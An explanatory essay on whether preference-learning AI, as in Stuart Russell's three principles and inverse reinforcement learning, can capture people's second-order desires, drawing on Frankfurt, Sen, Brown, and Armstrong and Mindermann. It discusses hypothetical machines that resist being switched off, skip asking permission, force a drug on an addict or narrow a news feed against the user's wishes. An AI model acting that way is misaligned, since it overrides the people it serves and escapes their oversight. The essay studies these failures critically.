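# Whether machines can capture all of a person's desires, and what follows for autonomy

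## Desires, second-order desires and machines that maximise preferences

A preference-maximising machine is an AI system whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It acts on its own estimate of those preferences, based mainly on what people do, rather than on a list it has been given. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed building AI this way. He thinks engineers have very little chance of writing down everything people care about, and that a capable machine pursuing an incomplete list could do enormous harm.

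The design relies on a loose connection between what people do and what they want. People want many things they never pursue. They also act on urges they wish they did not have, such as the urge to smoke another cigarette or spend another hour on the phone after midnight. So it is unclear whether a machine that starts from behaviour could ever learn everything a person wants. The question also bears on autonomy, in which people govern their lives by their own desires and reasons, because a machine might efficiently serve a desire the person would rather not have.

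Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson reprinted in the anthology *Free Will* (1982).

### Frankfurt's distinctions

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to eat, to sleep or to win an argument. Frankfurt uses "desire" broadly enough that a person can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that they want it, and even while sincerely believing that they don't. They can also want it while wanting something incompatible far more.

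Most of these desires never lead to action. The one that moves a person to act is the effective desire, which Frankfurt calls the person's will. Will in this technical sense has nothing to do with willpower, and it also differs from intention. Someone may firmly intend to work all afternoon and still spend it on the sofa because the desire to rest is stronger.

People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, certain first-order desires. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't take it if the craving ever came.

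A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to be moved to act by his desire to concentrate on his work. Unlike the physician, this man must already have the first-order desire, because he could not coherently want a desire to move him if he didn't have it. A person with a second-order volition therefore always has the first-order desire it concerns, even if that desire has never led to action. Second-order volitions need not be moral judgements, and Frankfurt allows that people may form them capriciously and without serious thought about what is at stake.

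He illustrates all this with three drug addicts, whose addictions have the same physical basis and the same irresistible force.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. It never does, so his craving is an unwanted effective desire, one he acts on while wishing that it did not move him. For Frankfurt, both desires are literally the addict's, and nobody else makes him take the drug. But by siding with the desire to refrain, the addict makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his.

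The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but has no view about which side should prevail. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can be clever, and the addict may plan carefully how to get the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be someone who wants it. Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions makes a creature a person, though he concedes that this use of "person" is somewhat arbitrary.

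The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. Like the unwilling addict, he has a second-order volition, but he wants his desire for the drug to prevail.

All three men take the drug. They differ in what each wants his will to be, or in whether he has any wish about it.

### Freedom of action and freedom of the will

Freedom of action is the freedom to do what one wants, while freedom of the will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the freedom to have the will one wants. A creature can have either without the other. An animal may be free to run in any direction it likes, yet nobody supposes that it has freedom of the will. A person may lose some freedom of action without realising it, for example when someone locks a door he hasn't yet tried, but he can still form his desires and decide among them as freely as before.

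In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a short handout for a metaphysics course, Sider uses conditionals to explain freedom of action and freedom of the will. Roughly, a person has freedom of action when she does what her will moves her to do and would have done something else if her will had been different. She has freedom of the will when she has the will she wants and would have had a different one if she had wanted it.

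The unwilling addict can have freedom of action in Sider's sense, because nothing prevents him from acting on his effective desire. But he lacks freedom of the will, because his will is not the one he wants. The wanton addict also lacks it, because he doesn't want any particular will. The willing addict has the will he wants, but he would have it even if he didn't want it, because the craving would still move him. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict's will is not free, but that he takes the drug freely and "of his own free will", because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to be effective. He may therefore be morally responsible for taking it. On Frankfurt's account, then, a person can act freely without having been able to will anything else.

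People can have or lack freedom of the will without a struggle. Frankfurt observes that among people who want to be kind, some are naturally moved by kindness, while others are moved by nastiness without forethought or resistance, and so lack freedom of the will in a very ordinary way.

Using second-order volitions to settle what a person really wants invites a regress, because one can ask whether the person wants those volitions, and whether they want to want them. Frankfurt replies that a person can identify so decisively with a first-order desire that no further question remains. Watson objects that higher-order desires are simply further desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them as well. He also asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a conditioned society, might have exactly the wills they want. Frankfurt's terms describe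 a conflict inside a person very well, but they may not show which of the conflicting desires reflects what the person really wants.

### Russell's three principles

Russell approaches the subject from engineering. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective, put it into the machine, and leave the machine to achieve it. This works on a simulated chessboard. In the real world, he argues, people are very unlikely to be able to specify their objectives completely and correctly, and mistakes matter more as machines become more capable.

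He gave everyday examples in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). A person who asks for coffee doesn't want it at all costs, such as an emptied bank account or a 300-mile walk across a desert. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport may want to turn round if the hospital rings about an injured child. Another person understands this without being told, but a machine with a fixed objective has only that objective to guide it. It has no reason to ask permission, because it assumes it already has all the relevant information, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then reach its objective.

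Writing a longer and more careful objective would not solve the problem, in Russell's view, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. He has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and says he can't tell which group he belongs to. So he would have the machine treat the objective as something to find out. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sets out three principles for doing so:

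1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the "ultimate source of information" about them.

Russell offers these principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to obey. The second principle is meant to keep the machine deferential. He and his colleagues develop this idea mathematically in models called assistance games.

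In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell defines preferences very broadly. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, as vividly as if you were living it, you could say which life you preferred or that you didn't mind. Preferences in this sense cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". Each person has their own, so the machine is not looking for one ideal set of values. Russell admits that this is an idealisation, if only because nobody is born with the preferences they have as an adult.

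Taken at face value, the definition can include second-order volitions, since people care about which of their desires they act on. Li (2021) accepts this in *Free Will and Machines*, an essay that applies Frankfurt's terms to Russell's principles, but argues that the third principle excludes them.

Russell also defines behaviour broadly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he includes spoken requests, a pointed silence after a question, and everything that people have ever written down or filmed. *Human Compatible* adds that it would probably be meaningless to say a preference existed if it had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice.

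Because behaviour is understood so broadly, an unacted-upon desire is different from an unelicited one. An unacted-upon desire is one that has not moved a person to act. An unelicited desire is one that no act, answer or measurement has yet revealed to the machine. A woman who has always wanted to play the piano but has never touched one has an unacted-upon desire. If she mentions it to the machine, it is no longer unelicited.

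### Learning what people want from what they do

Economists were inferring preferences from behaviour long before AI researchers took it up. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes revealed preference as an approach that infers what consumers prefer from what they choose when they could have afforded something else. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the idea in 1938, hoped to define preference by choice and do away with talk of mental states. Economists have largely not followed him in this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Beck, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that recent philosophical attempts to rescue the theory fail. Russell doesn't define preference by choice either, but treats choices as evidence of preferences.

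The main technique Russell has in mind is inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much the agent values it. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning observes behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Russell had the idea when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated cockroach to move like a real one and realised they didn't know what a real cockroach was optimising.

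In its Bayesian form the method begins with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises it as evidence arrives:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

*Human Compatible* gives the example of a robot that is unsure how much a traveller called Harriet cares about aisle seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares, and assumes that someone who cares would accept the window seat without checking 20% of the time and someone who doesn't care would do so 80% of the time. After watching her, it should lower the probability that she cares to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. This result depends both on Harriet's choice and on the 20% and 80% figures, which are the robot's assumptions about how people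 act given what they want.

Pieter Abbeel, a colleague of Russell's, used the method on model helicopters. The algorithm worked out what path an expert pilot was trying to fly, and then flew it better than the pilot had. Simply repeating the pilot's control movements worked badly because conditions are never quite the same twice.

Recommender systems are a more familiar example of software that responds to what people do. They choose which items, such as articles or videos, to show a user, often based on what that user has clicked on before. Many social media recommenders optimise for clicks as a fixed objective, so Russell treats them as a failure of the standard model, not as an example of his own proposal.

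### Four kinds of desire

The desires that matter here differ in whether the person has acted on them and whether the person endorses them. A person endorses a desire when they have a second-order volition to be moved by it. The examples below could all come from one man's week.

| | He endorses the desire | He wishes it would not move him |
|---|---|---|
| **He acts on it** | He wants to cook a proper dinner, does so, and is glad that he is like that. | *In dispute:* he wants to keep scrolling on his phone, does so until one in the morning, and wishes the desire to sleep had won. |
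| **He does not act on it** | *In dispute:* he wants to ring his brother, wants that desire to win, and never rings. | He wants to send a colleague a cutting reply, doesn't send it, and is relieved. |

In the undisputed cells, his behaviour is a fair guide to what he would want a machine to do. A machine that helped with dinner would serve a desire he endorses. One that never learned about the cutting reply would miss a desire, but he would be unlikely to object. In the disputed cells, his behaviour conflicts with his second-order volitions, so a machine guided only by his behaviour would give him more to scroll through and do nothing about his brother.

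Desires in the disputed cells often come in pairs, because acting on one usually means neglecting another. The unwilling addict has a desire in each cell, since he acts on his craving but not on his wish to refrain. The willing addict's craving belongs in the same cell as the dinner. The table has no place for the wanton addict, or for the many small desires, such as wanting to put the left shoe on first, that hardly anyone forms a second-order volition about.

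## The argument that some desires always stay out of a machine's reach

Li, who posted his essay on his website in May 2021, thinks that any machine built on Russell's principles would fail people in the same way it would fail the man who keeps scrolling and never rings his brother. He blames the third principle, because a machine can act only on the preferences it finds, and he argues that it will find very few by watching what people do.

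### The argument in steps

Li doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine built on Russell's principles learns what a person wants from that person's behaviour.
2. Behaviour shows only effective desires.
3. So the machine learns only about effective desires.
4. People also have desires that have not moved them to act, including some that they want to be moved by.
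5. So the machine leaves those desires out of account.
6. The machine satisfies the desires it has learned about as fully as it can.
7. So when a person's second-order volition conflicts with what they have done so far, the machine will work against the volition.

One of Li's examples is a person who wants to go to the gym to get strong but also wants to sit on the couch. He sits on the couch while wishing he had acted on the other desire, and an observer would see only that he is sitting there.

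Most of the argument rests on the second step, which can be read in two ways. It may mean that every act comes from an effective desire, which is true almost by definition. Or it may make the much bolder claim, which the third step depends on, that behaviour gives no evidence of any other desire. Suppose the man on the couch has paid for a gym membership and packs his kit every morning. He has acted on a desire to join and a desire to pack, but not on the desire to exercise, yet most people would guess that he has that desire too. Li goes straight from the first reading to the second. He says that behaviour captures only effective desires, then concludes that the machine has "no possibility of learning" the others.

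### The drug machine and the news feed

In Li's first case, a machine sees a drug addict repeatedly take the drug and concludes that he wants it and that this is the preference to satisfy. The addict has a strong second-order volition not to take the drug, but Li stipulates that the machine doesn't know this and can't deduce it from his behaviour.

If the machine's only job is to give the addict the drug or withhold it, it gives him the drug. Li thinks the result is worse if the machine must maximise the satisfaction of his preference. Once it is confident that he likes the drug, it calculates that feeding the drug directly into his body is faster than letting him take it. It also stops offering him the choice of going without, because the offer would use time or resources for no expected gain.

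The stipulation matters a good deal because Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to beat his addiction, and a machine that saw him ring a clinic or flush the drug away would have evidence that he wanted to quit. Li's addict leaves no such evidence. The last part of the story also depends on the machine being practically certain. If it thought there was even a modest chance that the man would say no, an offer that took a few seconds would be worth making.

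Li's second case is a news app that chooses articles for a user. At first the user wants to read liberal news, clicks mostly on *New York Times* articles and spends less time on Fox News articles. The app detects this pattern and fills the feed with the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and similar sources. It removes Fox and Breitbart, on the grounds that conservative articles would only distract the user from the ones they read.

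The user then hears about the dangers of media bias and forms a second-order volition to read more conservative counterpoints. Because they haven't acted on it yet, the app can't detect the change. It keeps leaving out conservative sources, so the user can't act on the new desire through the app. The mistake also perpetuates itself, because someone who never sees a conservative article clicks on none, just as someone who dislikes them would. Li proposes that the machine remain permanently uncertain about what people want.

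Li regards both cases as violations of freedom of the will in Frankfurt's sense, but the problem is different in each. The news reader has no objection to liberal news but wants something else as well. If a conservative article appeared in the feed, the reader would probably click on it, and the app could start to correct its mistake. In the addict's case, the problem is that the machine has correctly identified one of his desires and is helping him satisfy it. If his craving is as strong as those of Frankfurt's addicts, he would take the drug even if the machine offered him a choice every time.

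### Could the machine simply ask?

Li considers the objection that the machine could ask the addict which of his desires he wants it to satisfy, instead of waiting for him to do something revealing. Since Russell counts speech as behaviour, the machine would still be following his third principle.

Li has two replies. The first is that the addict turns his volition into an effective desire by answering. On this view, a second-order volition is second-order only until it moves a person to act, even if only to state a preference. Machines would then still learn only about effective desires.

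Someone who gives this reply can keep the second step of the argument but has to accept the objection. If people make a desire effective by telling a machine about it, and machines can learn about effective desires, then a machine can learn about any desire that a person can report. Once Li's addict says that he wants to stop, the machine has the information whose absence caused the problem. The reply also makes the second step impossible to refute, because any desire that showed up in behaviour would count as effective for that reason.

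It also doesn't fit Frankfurt's terms very well. When the addict tells the machine that he wants to stop, he is moved by a desire to tell it so, or perhaps by a desire for help. He wants to be moved by the desire to refrain from the drug, but that desire is as ineffective after the conversation as it was before, and an hour later he takes another dose. His second-order volition is still frustrated, even though he has told the machine about it. A machine can therefore learn about one desire from an act that a different desire produced, which the bolder reading of the second step rules out.

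Even after asking the addict what he wants, the machine needs a way to weigh his answer against his long history of drug-taking. He may also be mistaken about himself, or say whatever he thinks will please. But these are difficulties in interpreting evidence, and Li argued that the machine would have none.

### Missing data and missing marks

Li's second reply is more cautious. He says that even if a machine can learn some second-order desires by asking, it can never learn all of a person's desires, because there will always be some that it "can't prompt". This is hard to reconcile with the end of his essay, where he still concludes that machines cannot possibly know a person's second-order volitions. If asking reveals some of them, that conclusion is too strong.

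He says the desires that will always remain are those a person hasn't acted on, and adds in brackets "effective desires you act on but wish not to". These two kinds of desire cause different problems for a machine. A desire the person hasn't acted on may be missing from the data altogether, while an unwanted effective desire is in the data, perhaps thousands of times, with nothing to show that it is unwanted. The news feed is an example of the first problem. The drug machine is mainly an example of the second, although the addict's desire to refrain is also missing from the data.

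Watching for longer may help with missing data. Sooner or later the man on the couch may go to the gym, and the machine will then have something to record. But watching an addict take more doses won't supply the missing mark. Suppose a machine is trying to decide whether a man is a willing or an unwilling addict, and it goes only by whether he takes the drug. Since the craving is irresistible, either kind of addict would take it every time:

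P(takes the drug | willing) = P(takes the drug | unwilling) = 1

Under the Bayesian rule for inferring desires from behaviour, each new dose leaves the odds unchanged. If the machine initially assigns the two possibilities equal probability, it should still do so after a thousand doses. Meanwhile, it can correctly become more and more certain that the man wants the drug. Li's machine goes wrong by treating this certainty as proof that he also wants help taking it.

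Admittedly, the mark is itself a second-order volition, so a missing mark is only another piece of missing data. But the machine is in a much better position to ask about it. To discover the reader's new interest in conservative news, the app would have to ask about that subject out of all the subjects a person might become interested in. The drug machine has already identified the craving and needs only to ask the addict whether he wants help satisfying it. Unwanted effective desires are therefore among the easiest to ask about, and "can't prompt" describes them poorly.

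A machine that misses a desire will usually neglect it, which may do no harm if the person is happy to leave it unsatisfied. More harm can follow if the machine detects a desire but misses that the person doesn't want to have it, because it may then put all its effort into satisfying something the person is trying to resist.

### What "always" means

Li's claim that some desires will always remain is also ambiguous. It could mean either of the following:

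- At any time, some desire is still unelicited.
- Some desire can never be elicited.

Even if there are always some desires that the machine hasn't captured, it doesn't follow that there are some it will never capture. Suppose a person forms one new desire a day and the machine captures each one exactly a week later. After the first week, there are always seven desires that the machine hasn't captured yet, but it eventually captures each of them.

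The difference lies in the order of "every" and "some". If E(d, t) means that the machine has learned of desire d by time t, the two patterns are:

∀t ∃d ¬E(d, t): at every time there is some desire the machine has not learned of.

∃d ∀t ¬E(d, t): there is some desire the machine has not learned of at any time.

The desire can differ each time in the first pattern but must stay the same in the second. Even the second pattern doesn't imply that the machine *cannot* learn of the desire. If the person in the example dies, the machine never learns of the last seven desires, but it would have learned of them all if the person had lived another week.

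Li gives some support to the first claim by pointing out that people can form new second-order volitions at any time, and a machine can hardly ask about a volition before it exists. To support the second claim, he would need a desire that no question, observation or measurement could reveal, and neither of his cases contains one. The news reader could reveal the desire by typing a single sentence, and the addict could do so by answering yes or no.

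A better candidate is a desire that, as Frankfurt allows, a person sincerely denies having. If the machine asked about it, that person would give an honest but false answer. This shows that asking can fail, but not that every other method would, since friends sometimes notice that a man is in love before he does.

Li needs the second claim if he means that certain desires lie beyond the reach of any machine, and he hasn't established it. The first claim is enough to show that no machine ever has a complete record of what a person wants. His practical worry requires less than that. It requires only that some unelicited desire is relevant to what the machine is doing, and that the machine acts as though that desire didn't exist. Both conditions hold in the news feed case. It wouldn't matter to that reader if the app also lacked information about unrelated desires, such as what they wanted for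 breakfast.

Li's case is therefore much stronger as a warning against machines that are overconfident at a given moment than as a proof that some desires are permanently hidden from them.

### Sen on choice and preference

Economists debated the second step of Li's argument long before he wrote his essay. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen objected to inferring people's preferences from their choices. A choice is an act, while a preference is how someone ranks things in their own mind, and good manners or a sense of duty can lead people to choose something other than what they prefer.

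His best-known example, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts, concerns the last apple on a table. A guest who could take it or have nothing leaves it because other people are there, but he would have taken one if there had been two. These choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses one thing when a second is available may not, on another occasion, choose the second when the first is available. The guest chose nothing over an apple when there was one on the table, and an apple over nothing when there were two. He wanted an apple both times, and his behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows that it is rude to take the last one.

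*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If a dinner guest declined the last apple out of politeness, a machine that saw only that choice might infer that he didn't care for apples and fail to offer him one when he was home alone.

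Sen came closer to Li's subject in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economic theory gives each person a single preference ordering, which is supposed to represent their interests, their welfare, their view of what ought to be done, and their actual choices. He thought anyone who had no use for these distinctions would have to be rather foolish. He proposed adding metarankings, his term for rankings of preference orderings. One of the orderings being ranked might list a person's options by how good they would be for that person, another by how moral they are, and a third by what the person would in fact choose.

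Metarankings can also express which preferences a person would prefer to have. Sen's examples include people who wish they liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. Another is an addict who thinks that, given his present tastes, he is better off with heroin, but who would rather not have those tastes. Such preferences about preferences are very close to Frankfurt's second-order desires, although the two men developed their ideas independently.

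Sen then argues, as Li would 44 years later, that observing people's choices can reveal at most the ordering that describes those choices. To learn about their other orderings, he says, investigators need other sources of information, "including introspection and discussion". He doesn't conclude that these orderings are out of reach.

He sketches a way of using them to measure how much better off one outcome would make you than another. You rank the outcomes, and an investigator then shows you other rankings and asks which of them is closer to yours. Reversing a strong preference should take a ranking further from yours than reversing a weak one, so if your answers are consistent, the investigator can gradually work out the strength of your preferences as well as their order. Sen doesn't claim that this is the best method, but it does rely on asking. He therefore supports Li's argument as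 it applies to a machine that watches only choices, but he also supports Li's critics, who think a machine could find out more.

According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen argued that to say behaviour "reveals" a preference assumes that there is an inner state to reveal. The behaviour may not express that state, because people may be acting strategically, and one of their preferences may be to conceal the others. People's answers to a machine's questions may be unreliable for the same reasons.

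Some writers are less doubtful than Sen about what choices show. *Preference over preferences* treats choosing as something a person can value in itself, apart from what they get by it, and interprets acts of choosing as expressions of certain preferences. If that approach works, even choices may show more than Li allows.

### Brown on social media feeds

Li's news app is imaginary, but in *Recommended Selves* (2026), Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, makes a similar criticism of the recommender systems that billions of people use. He argues that these systems frustrate their users' second-order desires by design. They depend mainly on signals such as clicks, likes, comments and dwell time (how long a user lingers on an item), and he thinks these signals are a poor guide to what users want to want.

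He illustrates how such a system ranks posts with a simplified formula from Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray, in which P stands for probability:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The first four terms predict what the user will do, and the last three estimate what kind of item it is. No term represents whether the user wants to be moved by the desire to look at the item. The penalty for clickbait comes closest, since many people would rather not fall for it, but the formula gives it the same weight for someone who enjoys clickbait as for someone who is ashamed of clicking on it.

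To show how little the signals convey, Brown imagines scrolling past video x and stopping at video y for 12 seconds. The system will probably recommend more videos like y. He lists six things that might have happened.

| Why the video stayed on screen for 12 seconds | What the user would like to see in future |
|---|---|
| The user generally enjoys videos like y. | More videos like y |
| It was eye-catching. | Videos like x or y, with no preference between them |
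| It was eye-catching, but the user thinks such videos are a waste of time. | Videos like x |
| It was eye-catching, but the user thinks that videos like x and y are both a waste of time. | Another kind of video, z |
| The user had stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. | The 12 seconds give no indication |
| The user hated the video and watched it anyway. | No more videos like y |

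Recommending more videos like y is clearly right only in the first of these cases. In the third and fourth, the system has both of the problems that Li conflates, because it has no sign that the user disapproves of watching y and no record of their wish to see x or z. The user who was listening to their spouse presents a problem Li doesn't consider. He assumes that behaviour at least shows a machine which desires are effective, but this user had no desire to watch the video. Brown says that watch time barely counts as an action or a decision, even when the video did catch the user's eye.

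Real feeds are less rigid than Li's app. Most rank a post by estimating how people similar to the user have responded to similar posts. They may therefore show a Fox News article to a reader who has never clicked on one, because similar readers clicked on it. A system can thus sometimes serve a desire that the user has never acted on, although it can't tell whether the user wants to be moved by that desire. Platforms may also rearrange the highest-ranked posts to add variety, for example when they all come from the same person. But before ranking anything, a system may cut millions of items down to about 500 that seem likely to interest the user, and the user can't click on an article dropped at that stage.

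Like Sen, Brown thinks the solution is to ask. He argues that a recommender could hardly serve users' second-order desires without explicitly asking what they want it to recommend. Platforms could survey users and adjust each feed to the answers, or build recommenders that users can talk to and ask for more of something. Li's reader could then ask for conservative articles.

It would help only if the platform took the answers seriously. Brown quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who observes that recommenders treat behavioural signals as more truthful than the ratings users give. Many people also don't bother to answer. Stray and other colleagues reported in 2022 that many users see no point in using the controls platforms offer. Brown notes that this finding applies to existing controls, such as an option to see fewer posts of a certain kind, and not to recommenders that users could talk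 to.

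## The argument that even complete observation would leave desires undetermined

Li's machine goes wrong because it hasn't observed enough of the people it serves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, argue that a machine couldn't deduce what a person wants even if it had observed everything and could predict what the person would do in every situation, including situations that will never arise. They were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published the work at a machine-learning conference later that year as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

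Li thinks that some desires leave no trace in behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann think that behaviour, taken alone, doesn't settle any of them.

### Policies, planners and reward functions

The argument uses three terms. A policy is a complete account of what someone would do in each situation. A reward function here gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. For example, two people who like coffee equally may both walk to a café, but the one with the more forgetful planner may leave without a wallet.

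If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then:

p(R) = π

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person if together they produce that person's policy π. The machine can observe only π, and has to work out both p and R from it. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to make 12 and having to say what the first number is.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing. For simplicity, they also assume that people always act the same way in the same situation, but their results hold without that assumption.

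Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof is very short:

1. Take any policy, such as everything that one particular man would ever do.
2. Take any reward function, even one that prizes things he never pursues.
3. Define a planner that produces this man's policy whatever reward function it receives.
4. That planner produces his policy from the chosen reward function, so the two are compatible.

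Step 2 allowed any reward function at all, so his behaviour can't rule any of them out.

Most people would reject the planner in step 3 at once because it ignores the reward function, and human beings generally do things because they want something. But the machine can't learn from the man's policy that he acts on what he wants. A planner describes what he would do under every possible reward function, and he has only one. The machine therefore sees only what his planner does with that one, and has to guess what it would do with the others.

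### Four readings of a man who always takes a drug

If a man takes a drug whenever he can, at least four pairs fit his behaviour, and they call for very different kinds of help.

| Reading | Reward for taking it | Reward for abstaining | Planner | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and values the drug | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Supplying the drug |
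| He is perfectly perverse and hates the drug | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Keeping the drug away |
| He has no values and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Takes the drug | Nothing |
| He is compelled and values abstaining | 0 | 1 | Takes the drug, whatever the rewards | Making it possible to abstain |

The last two planners are identical here because the man has only one choice to make. In a fuller example, the compelled man might pursue his aims sensibly except where the drug was concerned.

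Observing more of his behaviour doesn't settle which reading is correct. Suppose he also rings a clinic every Monday. The compelled reading explains this easily, but the rational reading can too, if he values both the drug and a sympathetic voice on the telephone. The perverse man could hate the phone calls as well as the drug, and the rule-follower's rule could include ringing the clinic on Mondays.

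The fourth reading resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but Frankfurt regards the craving and the wish to refrain as two desires of the same man. Armstrong and Mindermann have a single reward function, so a craving must count either as something he values or as a fault in how he pursues what he values. Whoever draws the line between planner and reward function therefore decides which of the man's desires a machine should serve, which is the question second-order volitions were meant to answer.

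### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work for inferring a person's desires. They measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A programmer could take the shortest program that reproduces everything the man would do and turn it into a compatible pair by adding a few lines. One way is to give a reward of 1 to the action the program predicts and 0 to any other, with a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward. Another is to reverse both the rewards and the planner, so that he always picks the action he likes least. A third is to set every reward to zero and use the program itself as the planner. These three pairs correspond to the first three readings in the table,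 and each is barely longer than the original program.

A sensible pair must reproduce the man's behaviour and also separate his mistakes from his tastes, for example by treating his overpriced insurance as an error and his expensive coffee as a pleasure. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes the pair longer, so a machine that looked for the shortest pair would not choose it.

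This second part of the argument is less secure than the first. It assumes that there is no easy way to work out the man's mistakes from his behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem would fail if someone found such a way. Human minds might also contain something like goals and something like a planner. The shortest program for the man's behaviour might then already contain both, and the crude pairs, which are built from that program, would be slightly longer than the sensible one.

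Even so, reversing both the planner and the reward function in the sensible pair would produce exactly the same behaviour and add only a couple of minus signs. A difference that small can depend on the programming language, but a machine that chose the reversed pair would give the man what he most dislikes instead of what he wants.

Some researchers already use simplicity to argue for explanations without built-in values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their society, and that they construct their preferences from memories, social context and identity as they go. It invokes Occam's razor against theories that need both a utility function and a mechanism for maximising it. This is a much more serious proposal than explaining a man's behaviour by a fixed rule. But a machine that modelled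 people this way might predict them very well and still have no reward function to maximise.

A physicist can test a theory by its predictions, but all four readings of the drug-taker predict the same behaviour. This difference answers the objection that the argument proves too much, since anyone could rewrite the laws of physics as a bare list of events and nobody gives up on physics for that reason. Armstrong made the point about predictions in the discussion of *Heroin model*, his example of an AI that infers a person's values from drug use. He wrote that the AI's predictions were never in doubt, but "you can't derive a wants from a did".

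### How badly a machine could do

Armstrong and Mindermann also measure how badly a machine could serve someone if it guesses their desires wrong. Regret is the difference between the best result the machine could have achieved for that person and the result it did achieve. Their second theorem is that, whatever a machine does, its worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret that any course of action could produce.

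Suppose a machine decides each day whether to give the man his drug. If he values it, each day with the drug is worth 1 to him and each day without it is worth −1. If he hates it, the numbers are reversed. Over two days, a machine that always supplies the drug achieves 2 if he values it and −2 if he hates it. In the second case it could have achieved 2 by withholding the drug, so its worst-case regret is 4, the greatest possible. A machine that supplies the drug on only one of the two days achieves 0 either way, so its regret is 2. No plan has a lower worst-case regret, because any plan that achieves more than 0 under one reward function falls equally far below 0 under the other.

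Since every reward function is compatible with the man's behaviour, observing him can't lower this bound. But the bound concerns only the worst case. If the machine had good reason to think that hardly anyone is perfectly perverse, it could supply the drug and expect to do much better than half. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would have to get that reason from something other than the man's behaviour.

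### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call a reason that allows a machine to choose between two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy a "normative assumption". Because the pairs also produce the same observations, no amount of observation can justify the choice. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

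They give the example of a contestant in a spelling bee who is asked to spell "normative", begins "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot, and then blushes and looks at his feet. Nearly everyone would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. To reach that conclusion, a machine must assume that shame and regret are evidence of what people value, rather than just more noises and movements to predict. It must also avoid taking the assumption too far, since a machine that tried to minimise embarrassment might keep people away from spelling bees.

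A few assumptions like this make simplicity useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately.

Inverse reinforcement learning has always depended on assumptions of this kind. In Russell's example, a robot saw Harriet accept a window seat without checking and concluded that she probably didn't care about aisle seats. The robot had assumed one figure for how often people who care do this and another for people who don't. With those figures swapped, it would have put the probability that she cared at 80% after seeing the same behavior.

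### Why answers need interpreting too

A machine that knew a man's whole policy would already know how he would answer any question, so asking him what he wants can't add anything to the observations that Armstrong and Mindermann allow the machine.

Suppose the drug-taker says that he wants to stop. On the compelled reading, he is telling the truth. On the rational reading, he may be saying it because he values his doctor's good opinion. On the rule-following reading, he says it because his rule includes those words. The machine can use his answer to distinguish these readings only if it assumes that people generally mean what they say, or at least do so under certain conditions, such as when they are calm and have nothing to gain by lying.

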